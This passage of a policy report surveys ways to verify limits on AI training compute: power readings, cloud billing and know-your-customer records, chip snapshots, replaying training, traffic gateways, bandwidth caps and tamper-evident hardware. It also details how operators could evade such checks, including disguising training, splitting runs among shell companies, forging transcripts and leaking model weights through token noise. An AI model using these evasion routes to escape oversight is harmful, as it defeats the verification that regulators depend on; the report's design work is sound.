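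Grid rules may make power-smoothing equipment common. NERC's guidance mentions smoothing by the GPUs themselves and storage in the racks, according to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026). In the *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), California's grid operator (California ISO) and several utilities propose that large sites change their demand by no more than 20 MW per minute, averaged over ten minutes. This limit would leave a once-a-second rhythm largely intact, because the swings cancel out in the average. But they are also considering limits on repeated cycling, which could remove much of the signal.

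The verifier could also benefit from meters installed for grid monitoring. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes a recommendation that transmission companies use high-speed monitors that can detect oscillations. Many sites may therefore have suitable meters before any agreement on AI exists, although a foreign verifier would still have to decide whether to trust them.

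If storage hides the rhythm, the verifier can place a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage unit itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither is difficult if the storage serves a whole building. If it is inside the racks, the verifier needs access much closer to the chips and loses much of the convenience of a building-level meter.

### The three studies side by side

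| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Current probe on one GPU | Current probe on one GPU | Power meter for a rack or building |
| Data | 1,610 real recordings of five seconds | 23.4 hours of real recordings | Simulated power readings |
| Examples of training needed | Yes | Only to check the monitor | No, but it assumes a rhythm |
| Undisguised training | 94–100% detected | About 100% of windows detected | At least 96% detected in five minutes |
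| Hardest disguise tested | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with the added rule | All windows detected | 27% of windows detected, 87% of runs within a day |
| Errors on ordinary work | About 3% of recordings mislabelled, including missed training | One false alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | 1% of windows, about 0.1% of day-long runs |
| Cost of hiding | 28–69% of training speed | Not measured | 93–267% more compute |
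| Meaning of an alarm | Probably training | Undeclared work | A rhythm like that of training |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the disguises and the permitted work differ. Kimpson's experiment has the highest detection rates but also the shortest list of permitted work. The building-level meter would be the easiest to install, but its results have the least support from real measurements.

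The sensors might work well together. A verifier could start with one meter per building, then attach probes to a sample of GPUs in any building whose meter shows an unexplained rhythm. This would keep the number of probes manageable, but the probes would also miss any run that the meter missed, so some should go on GPUs chosen at random.

### How much computing can a power reading rule out?

These detectors try to identify the kind of work, but a rule with a training threshold also depends on the amount. Every operation uses energy, so total energy use gives some indication of the amount, but the energy per operation varies greatly. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. The same total energy use could therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

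β is the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading can't rule out, divided by the most computing the machine could have done in that time at the declared number format. If β is 0.1, hidden work could take up to a tenth of the machine's capacity without contradicting the reading.

Even when the verifier can confirm the number format of the declared work, the upper limit on β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes conditions that may never occur together and counts hidden operations that only multiply zeros, which would train nothing. But two experimental runs used the same total energy even though one was honest and the other included hidden work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. The true value of β for that chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

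A site with 50,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed. Nobody has shown that the results for one A100 apply to a whole site, but if they did, hidden work at 41% of capacity would come to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. That is more than the old American threshold, so the energy reading alone couldn't rule out a violation.

The upper limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own machines and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and if the hidden work resembles a real language model on a chip that stays in use. At the same imaginary site, this would leave room for about 2.5 × 10^25 hidden operations. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1 even if the verifier repeats all of the declared work. No ready method exists for reading the clock speed from outside, though an antenna beside the rack might work.

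## What can cloud providers' records show?

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents because it bills for them by the hour, so it doesn't have to infer the number from power readings. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what else these companies know, using their privacy policies and interviews with six of them. Providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data, but they have plenty of other information.

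| Information | Do providers have it? | What it helps to show | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Amount of compute | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Amount and kind of work | To some extent, probably by working more slowly |
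| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Amount and kind of work | To some extent, probably by working more slowly |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Details such as which data went into a model | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most useful for checking whether a customer has exceeded a training threshold, because a customer can lie about its name or plans but can't use 40,000 chips while paying for only 400.

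### From a bill to an estimate

The amount of compute follows from four numbers:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill shows 86.4 million chip-hours, or 3.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the chips could perform at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the old American threshold of 10^26. The total would be below the threshold if utilisation averaged less than 32%, so a provider that measures how busy the chips are can tell much more reliably whether the customer crossed it.

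Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator who used their figure to decide which customers to watch would miss some that could cross the threshold.

The bill covers everything the customer did, including failed experiments and smaller models. Egan and Heim (2023) estimate in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run. The customer in the example may therefore have used only 3 to 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model.

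Bills are better for ruling out violations. If a customer's chips couldn't have reached the threshold even at full speed, no single run on them did. The provider has to use the right top speed in this calculation, though, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

The order itself can help a provider guess whether the work is training, because a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is more likely than most to be planning a large training run. Heim and colleagues expect the chips in such a run to be busy at a fairly constant level, communicate in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot service has to receive questions and send answers all day. They suggest that providers ask large customers to declare their work, compare each declaration with these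 signs and follow up on unclear cases, since even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments give cloud providers formal duties, much as they already require banks to watch for money laundering. One duty would be to keep information about large customers and release it when the law requires, for example after an accident involving an AI system.

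As verifiers, cloud providers would check what customers tell them. A customer might say that it trained several small models rather than one large one. The bill would be the same either way, but the traffic between machines would help to show which chips had worked together.

Cloud providers could enforce rules by slowing down or cutting off a customer's work, or by refusing to supply enough chips for a very large run until the customer proved it had notified the government. Providers can already close an account, but they can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, partly because a government may have evidence from other sources and partly because a violation may call for a fine rather than a shutdown.

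Egan and Heim's earlier plan focuses on who the customer is. It borrows "know your customer" rules from banking but applies them only to customers whose total compute reaches a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the compute used to train GPT-4. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off access at the threshold unless it had verified the company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also ask what the compute was for and report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unexplained funding.

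They expected this to affect very few customers, since most use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Customers also usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. The plan therefore seems much less intrusive than checking everyone who rents a server.

Relying on cloud providers' records still requires someone to check the providers. American banks, for example, largely ignored their own reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

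### What the law requires in 2026

Executive Order 14110 began to build such a system in the United States. It required companies to report large training runs and any computing cluster with a fast enough network and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

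In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and report certain training runs, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, the rule had no compute threshold for identity checks and did not apply them to American customers.

The proposed rule also rested on an order from President Trump's first term, so it didn't automatically lapse when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. But it seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's guide, also treats it as not yet final.

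American policy has since focused on keeping Chinese companies away from advanced chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that customers headquartered in China might be training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Miller Chevalier thinks the warning could make it easier to hold providers responsible for knowing about a violation. A bill introduced in June 2026 would let providers voluntarily report suspicious use (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

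In November 2026 the department went further with a rule on remote access. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, so some duties may not apply yet. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the rule came amid suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

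This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is based and how much compute it gets, and a company based in California could train a model of any size without needing a licence.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. The EU also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, though for environmental reasons. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the United States and Britain all depended on compute figures supplied by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Cloud bills could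 provide a check on rented chips fairly quickly, because the records already exist.

### Dividing the work among providers

A customer could try to avoid notice by dividing a large training run among several accounts or companies. Researchers call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold for American banks. The accounts might train the same model one after another, or train it at the same time and exchange updates.

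Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make it difficult to evade detection by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers. Few companies can supply chips on that scale. The argument is much weaker for smaller violations. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, a developer could keep each part of a 1.5 × 10^26 run under the limit by using only two providers.

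Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, have a more general answer, which is to add the parts back together:

1. Each provider flags jobs that might be training because of their total compute, their speed or the capacity of the connections between machines. To catch small parts of a large run, the limit on total compute is far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 operations when the threshold is 10^26.
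2. Providers share their records of these jobs with each other or with a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name.
3. The central body adds up each customer's successive jobs. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. It asks for an inspection if the total is over the threshold, or if the customer is using compute fast enough to get there within about three years.

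Dividing a run into successive parts then achieves nothing, because the total stays the same. Parts that run at the same time have to exchange large updates. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and in ordinary training the parts exchange roughly that much after every step. Newer methods communicate about 500 times less often, but over 100,000 steps they would still need 200 exchanges, or about 400 terabytes. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to stand out because a training run normally has little reason to send data outside its own site.

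They admit that their method would fail if developers learned to train large models in parts that hardly communicate. The low-communication experiments they cite used only four servers with eight GPUs each, about a thousandth of the scale of frontier training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less optimistic, concluding that low-communication training already makes it much more feasible to divide a run among providers, that customers could probably mask the communication, and that work on customer identification is falling behind.

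### What the providers would have to share

Seferis and Fist's argument is convincing if providers identify their customers correctly and pool their records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, which would make pooling technically simple. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, Europe and China would have to agree on a common system. Without one, a customer could place part of a training run with a provider that doesn't pool its records, or in an undeclared data centre.

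Competing companies may also worry that sharing customer information would break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance and point out that American authorities have accepted similar sharing of information about cyberattacks. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

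False identities are harder to deal with. The method totals each customer's jobs separately, so ten shell companies with a hidden common owner would look like ten unrelated customers. Traffic between their jobs might reveal the connection if the jobs ran at the same time, but jobs run one after another would leave much less evidence. The method therefore needs ownership checks, which the stalled American rule would have required for foreign customers.

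The providers also have to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails completely if customers can disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist anticipate this objection, arguing that a disguise can add fake activity but can't reduce the compute a run needs, so simple limits will still catch it. They are right that a disguise can't reduce the compute, but the limits are so low that they would also catch many innocent customers. About 290 H100s running for 100 days would reach 10^24 operations, and a chatbot business could easily use that many. The rate limit is also low, since 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in three years.

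Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect few customers to be large enough to need one. That expectation was more plausible when frontier chips were scarce than it is now, when there are about 20 million. To limit inspections to a reasonable number, providers would need a way to distinguish training from inference among the flagged jobs, and Rahman and Tajdari's warning applies to that step.

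### When the operator owns the data centre

A bill is good evidence because two parties with different interests agree on it. The provider wants payment for every hour, and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no such bill. It may keep detailed records of chip use, but it writes them itself and would benefit from changing them.

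This gap covers many of the most important developers. Google and Meta run their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties with the cloud companies that supply them. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with shared interests have unusually strong incentives to file false reports together. They suggest a whistleblower scheme, licences for large providers, limits on the closest partnerships and direct inspections by the regulator. Egan and Heim propose extending record-keeping duties to chips that a company uses itself, which would at least make a false record an offence.

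A national regulator can enforce such duties with searches and fines. A foreign government can't, and it may not trust even an independent cloud company in the other country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the intelligence services when asked, and American law can compel providers to hand over customers' data. If the state is the operator, it can write the records or order a provider to change them. A rival government would have to treat those records as part of the operator's declaration and look for evidence that the operator doesn't control.

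## How can an operator's declared work be checked?

A verifier can test an operator's records without trusting them. The operator declares which model, code and data a chip used, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that it gives the right numbers. This is a stricter test than classifying work by its power use, where the verifier guesses what a chip is doing and disguised training only has to resemble permitted work. Kimpson's monitor lies somewhere between the two, because it compares a chip's power use with recordings of declared work.

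The burden of proof also moves to the operator. An operator that can't explain what a group of chips did last month has a problem, even if the verifier has no theory of its own about what they did. The drawback is that the operator has to keep detailed records and submit some of them for examination.

### Shavit's scheme

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both build on a scheme that Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It works as follows:

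1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The operator keeps this snapshot. The firmware stores a hash of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
2. During training, the operator saves a transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the parameters at regular intervals). It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which fix the contents without revealing them.
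3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run it came from.
5. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, the verifier repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that each one ends close to the recorded checkpoint.
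6. The same cluster tests whether the run kept the rule, for instance by adding up its compute.

The snapshots let a verifier check that the transcript matches what the chip actually ran. A model's parameters depend on every step of its training, so it should be very hard to invent a harmless run that produces the same millions of numbers. The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand.

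Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone solves this, he would exempt some chips from monitoring, and the guarantee would cover only those the operator agrees to have monitored. The scheme also needs tamper-resistant chips, and many of those already in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Later designs are therefore meant to get similar evidence from equipment outside the chip.

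### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction *f* of the operator's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check *s* chips at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one chip that took part is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

This has the same form as the formula for random checks of records. If an operator owns a million H100s and uses 29,000 of them for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, *f* is 0.029. Checking 10 chips gives about a 25% chance of catching the run, checking 79 gives 90%, and checking 157 gives 99%.

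The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of catching a 100-day run. The last column is roughly the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s in the run | Checks if the operator owns 100,000 | Checks if it owns 1 million | Checks among 20 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 793 | 7,939 | 159,000 |
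| 10^25 | 2,900 | 79 | 793 | 15,900 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 7 | 79 | 1,590 |

These numbers hold only if the register is complete, because inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on it. The operator must also be unable to influence which chips are chosen or replace a chip before the inspectors arrive, and every chip in the run must carry evidence the inspectors will recognise. If only half of them do, *f* is effectively halved, and the inspectors need 158 checks instead of 79.

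Some chips in Shavit's scheme might not have taken a snapshot in time. If a chip takes *r* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one in *t* days is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With an average of one snapshot every ten days, the chance is 95% over 30 days. A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold doesn't incriminate the operator, who could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs at least twice the size the verifier is looking for, though the verifier can compensate by looking for runs half as large as the legal limit. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors then get more chances to check each one.

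Shavit estimated that it would take 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His figure is higher than the table suggests because he assumed chips three times as fast as an H100, running at full speed. He also assumed a total of 10 million chips. With 20 million, the number of inspectors would double, which still seems modest for a treaty of this importance.

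### Repeating part of a training run

Inspecting chips achieves little if the operator can forge the transcripts. Repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample.

Baker and colleagues say that a declaration must pass two tests. The first, faithfulness, is that running the declared job produces the declared result. The second, uniqueness, is that producing such a declaration without having run that job is impractical. A verifier can test faithfulness by repeating part of the work, but uniqueness is much harder to establish, as some possible forgeries show.

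An operator could claim that a snapshot was the random starting point of a run that hadn't begun. The verifier can prevent this by requiring every run to start from numbers from an agreed random-number generator.

An operator could also join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one containing the join, and a verifier that repeats 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments has only a 5% chance of including it. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little compute, so that it can run them on every segment. It can look for a sudden jump in the parameters, or check that the model has memorized its most recent training data best.

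A more devious operator could write a "training" program that copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. The verifier might respond by requiring code with a fixed structure that computes every parameter update from the model's errors.

Shavit suggests making the operator log a hash of its settings and data before training starts. The operator can't know at that point what the parameters will be when a chip takes a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. But this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during training. This is a serious gap because frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

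Nobody has proved that any of these tests is secure. Shavit adapted his from proof of learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers soon found forgeries that passed the original version. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments on the newer defences. The verifier does have one advantage, because the operator must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the verifier will use.

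### When the same job gives different numbers

Even an honest operator may fail a check that requires results to match exactly, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine instead adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

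A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling, so the total can differ slightly between runs. That difference may change one word of a chatbot's answer, and every later word depends on the changed one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random word choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

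For training, the verifier can accept any result within a small distance of the recorded checkpoint. A strict limit makes forgery harder but will also reject some honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues found a more precise test for inference. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, so anyone who knows the starting value, called the seed, can reproduce it. The verifier puts the operator's text through its own copy of the model, adds the same noise, and calculates for each token

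δ = highest total − total of the token that the operator reported

If both sides chose the same token, δ is zero. Rounding sometimes swaps two tokens with nearly equal totals, which gives a small δ. A different model, or a version of the same model that uses less computation, makes δ larger or more often nonzero. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares it with the average from runs known to have used the declared model. Checking usually takes less computing time than generating, because the model can process the finished text in a single pass.

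In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a full-precision model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's working memory was compressed, to 8 bits. The method was weaker when the verifier had to allow for several types of GPU. In that case, it could not reliably detect a small change in the amount of randomness for the largest model.

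This is a strong result, and the test places almost no burden on the operator. But the verifier needs the model's parameters and the seed, so checking a secret model would still require a trusted cluster. The test also confirms only that a particular model produced a particular text, and the same chips could have run other computations in the remaining time.

Operators might be able to remove the differences altogether. Baker and colleagues list six causes and a remedy for each. For example, the operator can record its seeds, repeat whole batches of requests rather than single ones, and use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives the same results however it groups requests, apparently with little loss of speed.

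### Accounting for the chips' time

A verifier could confirm every declared job and still miss an undeclared one. Compute accounting addresses this by asking whether the declared jobs are enough to explain how the chips spent their time. In the simplest of the three versions that Baker and colleagues describe,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

The site in the earlier example has 50,000 H100s, which provide 5 million GPU-days over 100 days. At 40% utilisation, confirmed jobs totalling 1.5 × 10^26 operations account for 4.3 million GPU-days, or 87%. The rest would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, so the verifier can rule out a hidden run of 10^26 but not one of 10^25.

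The answer depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose the operator achieves 50% but the verifier assumes 40%. The operator can then declare work that took 4 million GPU-days, have it account for all 5 million, and use the other million for a hidden run of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The verifier should therefore assume that the operator is very efficient, but this penalises honest operators who are less efficient. If a site spends the whole 100 days on inference at 10% utilisation and the verifier assumes 40%, the site can account for only 1.25 million of its 5 million GPU-days. The missing 3.75 million would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilisation achievable in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it. The verifier could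 also check whether each chip's power use over time fits its declared job.

An operator might also exaggerate its declared work, either by declaring the same job twice or by adding calculations to its code that it never performed. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues expect the added calculations to be harder to detect.

### Recording the traffic in and out

All these checks need records that the operator can't rewrite later. Shavit's scheme gets them from the chips. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed getting them from the cables, by putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

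The device calculates hashes of the messages that pass through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the messages. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the messages that produce them. A separate secure facility can then repeat the work and check that the declared model gives the same output.

The hashes commit the operator to one version of what entered and left the building, and when, but not to an account of what the chips did in between. The device is mainly meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out. Successful checks on enough of the traffic would also suggest that the chips had little time for undeclared work.

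Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the operator can see that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can see that the operator hasn't altered them. Network messages contain fields that an operator could use to secretly send out information. The device overwrites these with random numbers that the two sides generate together, each committing to its own number before seeing the other's. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't encode information.

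Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator of a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could reduce this considerably.

So far the design exists only on paper and as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Similar components are already on the market, and stock exchanges use some of them to record trades. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

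The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because the verifier has to tolerate small differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close the leak. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio. Even then, an operator could secretly train a forbidden model and keep it in the building until withdrawing from the agreement.

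Recording the traffic between chips would reveal more about the work, but the verifier could store only samples of it. Baker and colleagues estimate that each recording point would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such recordings that the chips ran only the declared code.

### Slowing the links between chips

A verifier could also make a large run impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and switches in person and with cameras, without seeing any code.

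The idea relies on training having to send far more data between pods than inference does. Pods that train one model together have to exchange large updates after every step. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is about 810 gigabytes. A step took 6.2 seconds in the original training run, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. A pod running the finished model mostly exchanges text. Even at 40,000 tokens per second, with 17 bits per token, it needs only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

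Scher and Thiergart then allow for methods that make updates 100 times smaller and exchange them 100 times less often. Training would still need 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would make this kind of training about 100 times slower. That margin could shrink as methods for training across distant sites improve. If updates were exchanged 500 times less often, as in the methods Seferis and Fist describe, the limit would make training only about 20 times slower.

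A pod could still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 227 days to reach 10^24 operations and 62 years to reach 10^26. The limit could therefore enforce a high threshold without anyone inspecting the work.

The bandwidth limit would also hinder permitted work, including work with images and video, which need more bandwidth than text. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would have to keep these connections short, because pods could also use them to exchange training updates. A hidden wireless link as fast as a 5G phone could defeat the limit, so the researchers suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

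A government that left the agreement could restore the fast connections. Chips that can run models but can't train them would be a more lasting restriction. But MIRI points out that today's specialised inference chips weren't designed to prevent training, and that a determined state might manage to train models on them anyway.

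## Can both sides trust the monitors, and what do the monitors expose?

A government that doesn't believe an operator's records will want its own monitors in the building. It will worry that the operator might forge evidence, while the operator will worry that the monitors will be used to steal its secrets or, if they have any control over the chips, to switch them off. Both worries can be reasonable, and a remedy for one often makes the other worse. For example, sealing a power probe so that the operator can't tamper with it also stops the operator from checking what is inside.

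Much depends on who makes a monitor, who has physical possession of it and who can change it.

| Monitor | Who makes it | Who holds it | Who could alter it or its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | The chip company | The operator | The operator, through the host computer; the chip company, through the chip's firmware |
| Power probe | The verifier or its supplier | The verifier owns it, but it sits on the operator's site | The verifier; the operator, if nobody guards it |
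| Cloud billing records | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider, or a government that can give it orders |
| Traffic recorder on a site's cables | Both sides, from parts that each can check | It sits on the operator's site | Neither side alone, if the design works |
| Separate processor that guards the chip (proposed) | A factory under joint supervision | The operator | Whoever approves its software updates; the factory |

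The chip's own readings are the hardest for a verifier to trust. According to Monfared and colleagues, even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its use, and software with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. A probe owned by the verifier avoids that problem, but the operator could still tamper with the probe or corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the verifier compares its readings with.

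### Signed readings and secure start-up

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are tamper-resistant functions, in a chip or a device attached to it, that report or restrict the chip's use. They are meant to make the chip's own reports trustworthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts these mechanisms would need.

Digital signatures help the verifier trust the readings. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to calculate a signature for each report. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing one requires the private key. If the operator changes a reading from 700 watts to 300, the signature no longer matches. To prevent the operator from replaying an old report, the verifier can send a new random number each time and require the chip to include it in the signed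 report.

Signed readings can't be trusted if the operator can copy the key, because another machine could then sign invented ones. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want each chip to generate its own key internally and never release it, and a public register to list the matching public keys.

A signature also shows only who sent a reading. If the operator can reset the counter before the chip signs the result, the verifier receives a genuine signature on a false number. Today's chips let users reset their operation counters because the counters are meant to help programmers find faults. A meter for verification would need a counter that only goes up and keeps its total when the power goes off. This is difficult because permanent memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy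 for one last save if someone cuts the power.

The meter depends on the chip's firmware, which an operator might replace with a version that reports false readings. Secure boot makes the chip check a signature on its firmware before running it. Baker and colleagues want this feature to be at least tamper-evident, and they count turning it off as tampering.

Secure boot gives a lot of power to whoever signs the firmware, which is currently the chip company. A Chinese verifier, for example, might not trust firmware that only Nvidia can approve or read. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the company's signing authority and transfer it to the verifier, but the operator would then need a rival's approval to update its own machines.

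The same technology can restrict a chip. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid digital licence, which covers a set amount of computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to prevent obvious kinds of cheating. The issuer signs each licence so that nobody can counterfeit it, names one chip on it so that other chips can't use it, and numbers it so that the chip can reject an old one. In one version of the scheme, a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. With offline licensing, though, a foreign issuer could shut down much of the AI industry in a country that imports its chips by not issuing new licences.

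### How much tamper protection is enough?

No realistic attacker could alter a tamper-proof device. A tamper-evident device can be opened, but an inspector will see that it has been. Some devices also respond to an attack, for instance by deleting their keys.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Sampling supports this argument, because a few dozen random checks would probably catch an operator that had to tamper with every chip in a large run. Inspectors would need to recognise the damage, and each chip would need its own key, so that a key stolen from one couldn't sign reports for the others.

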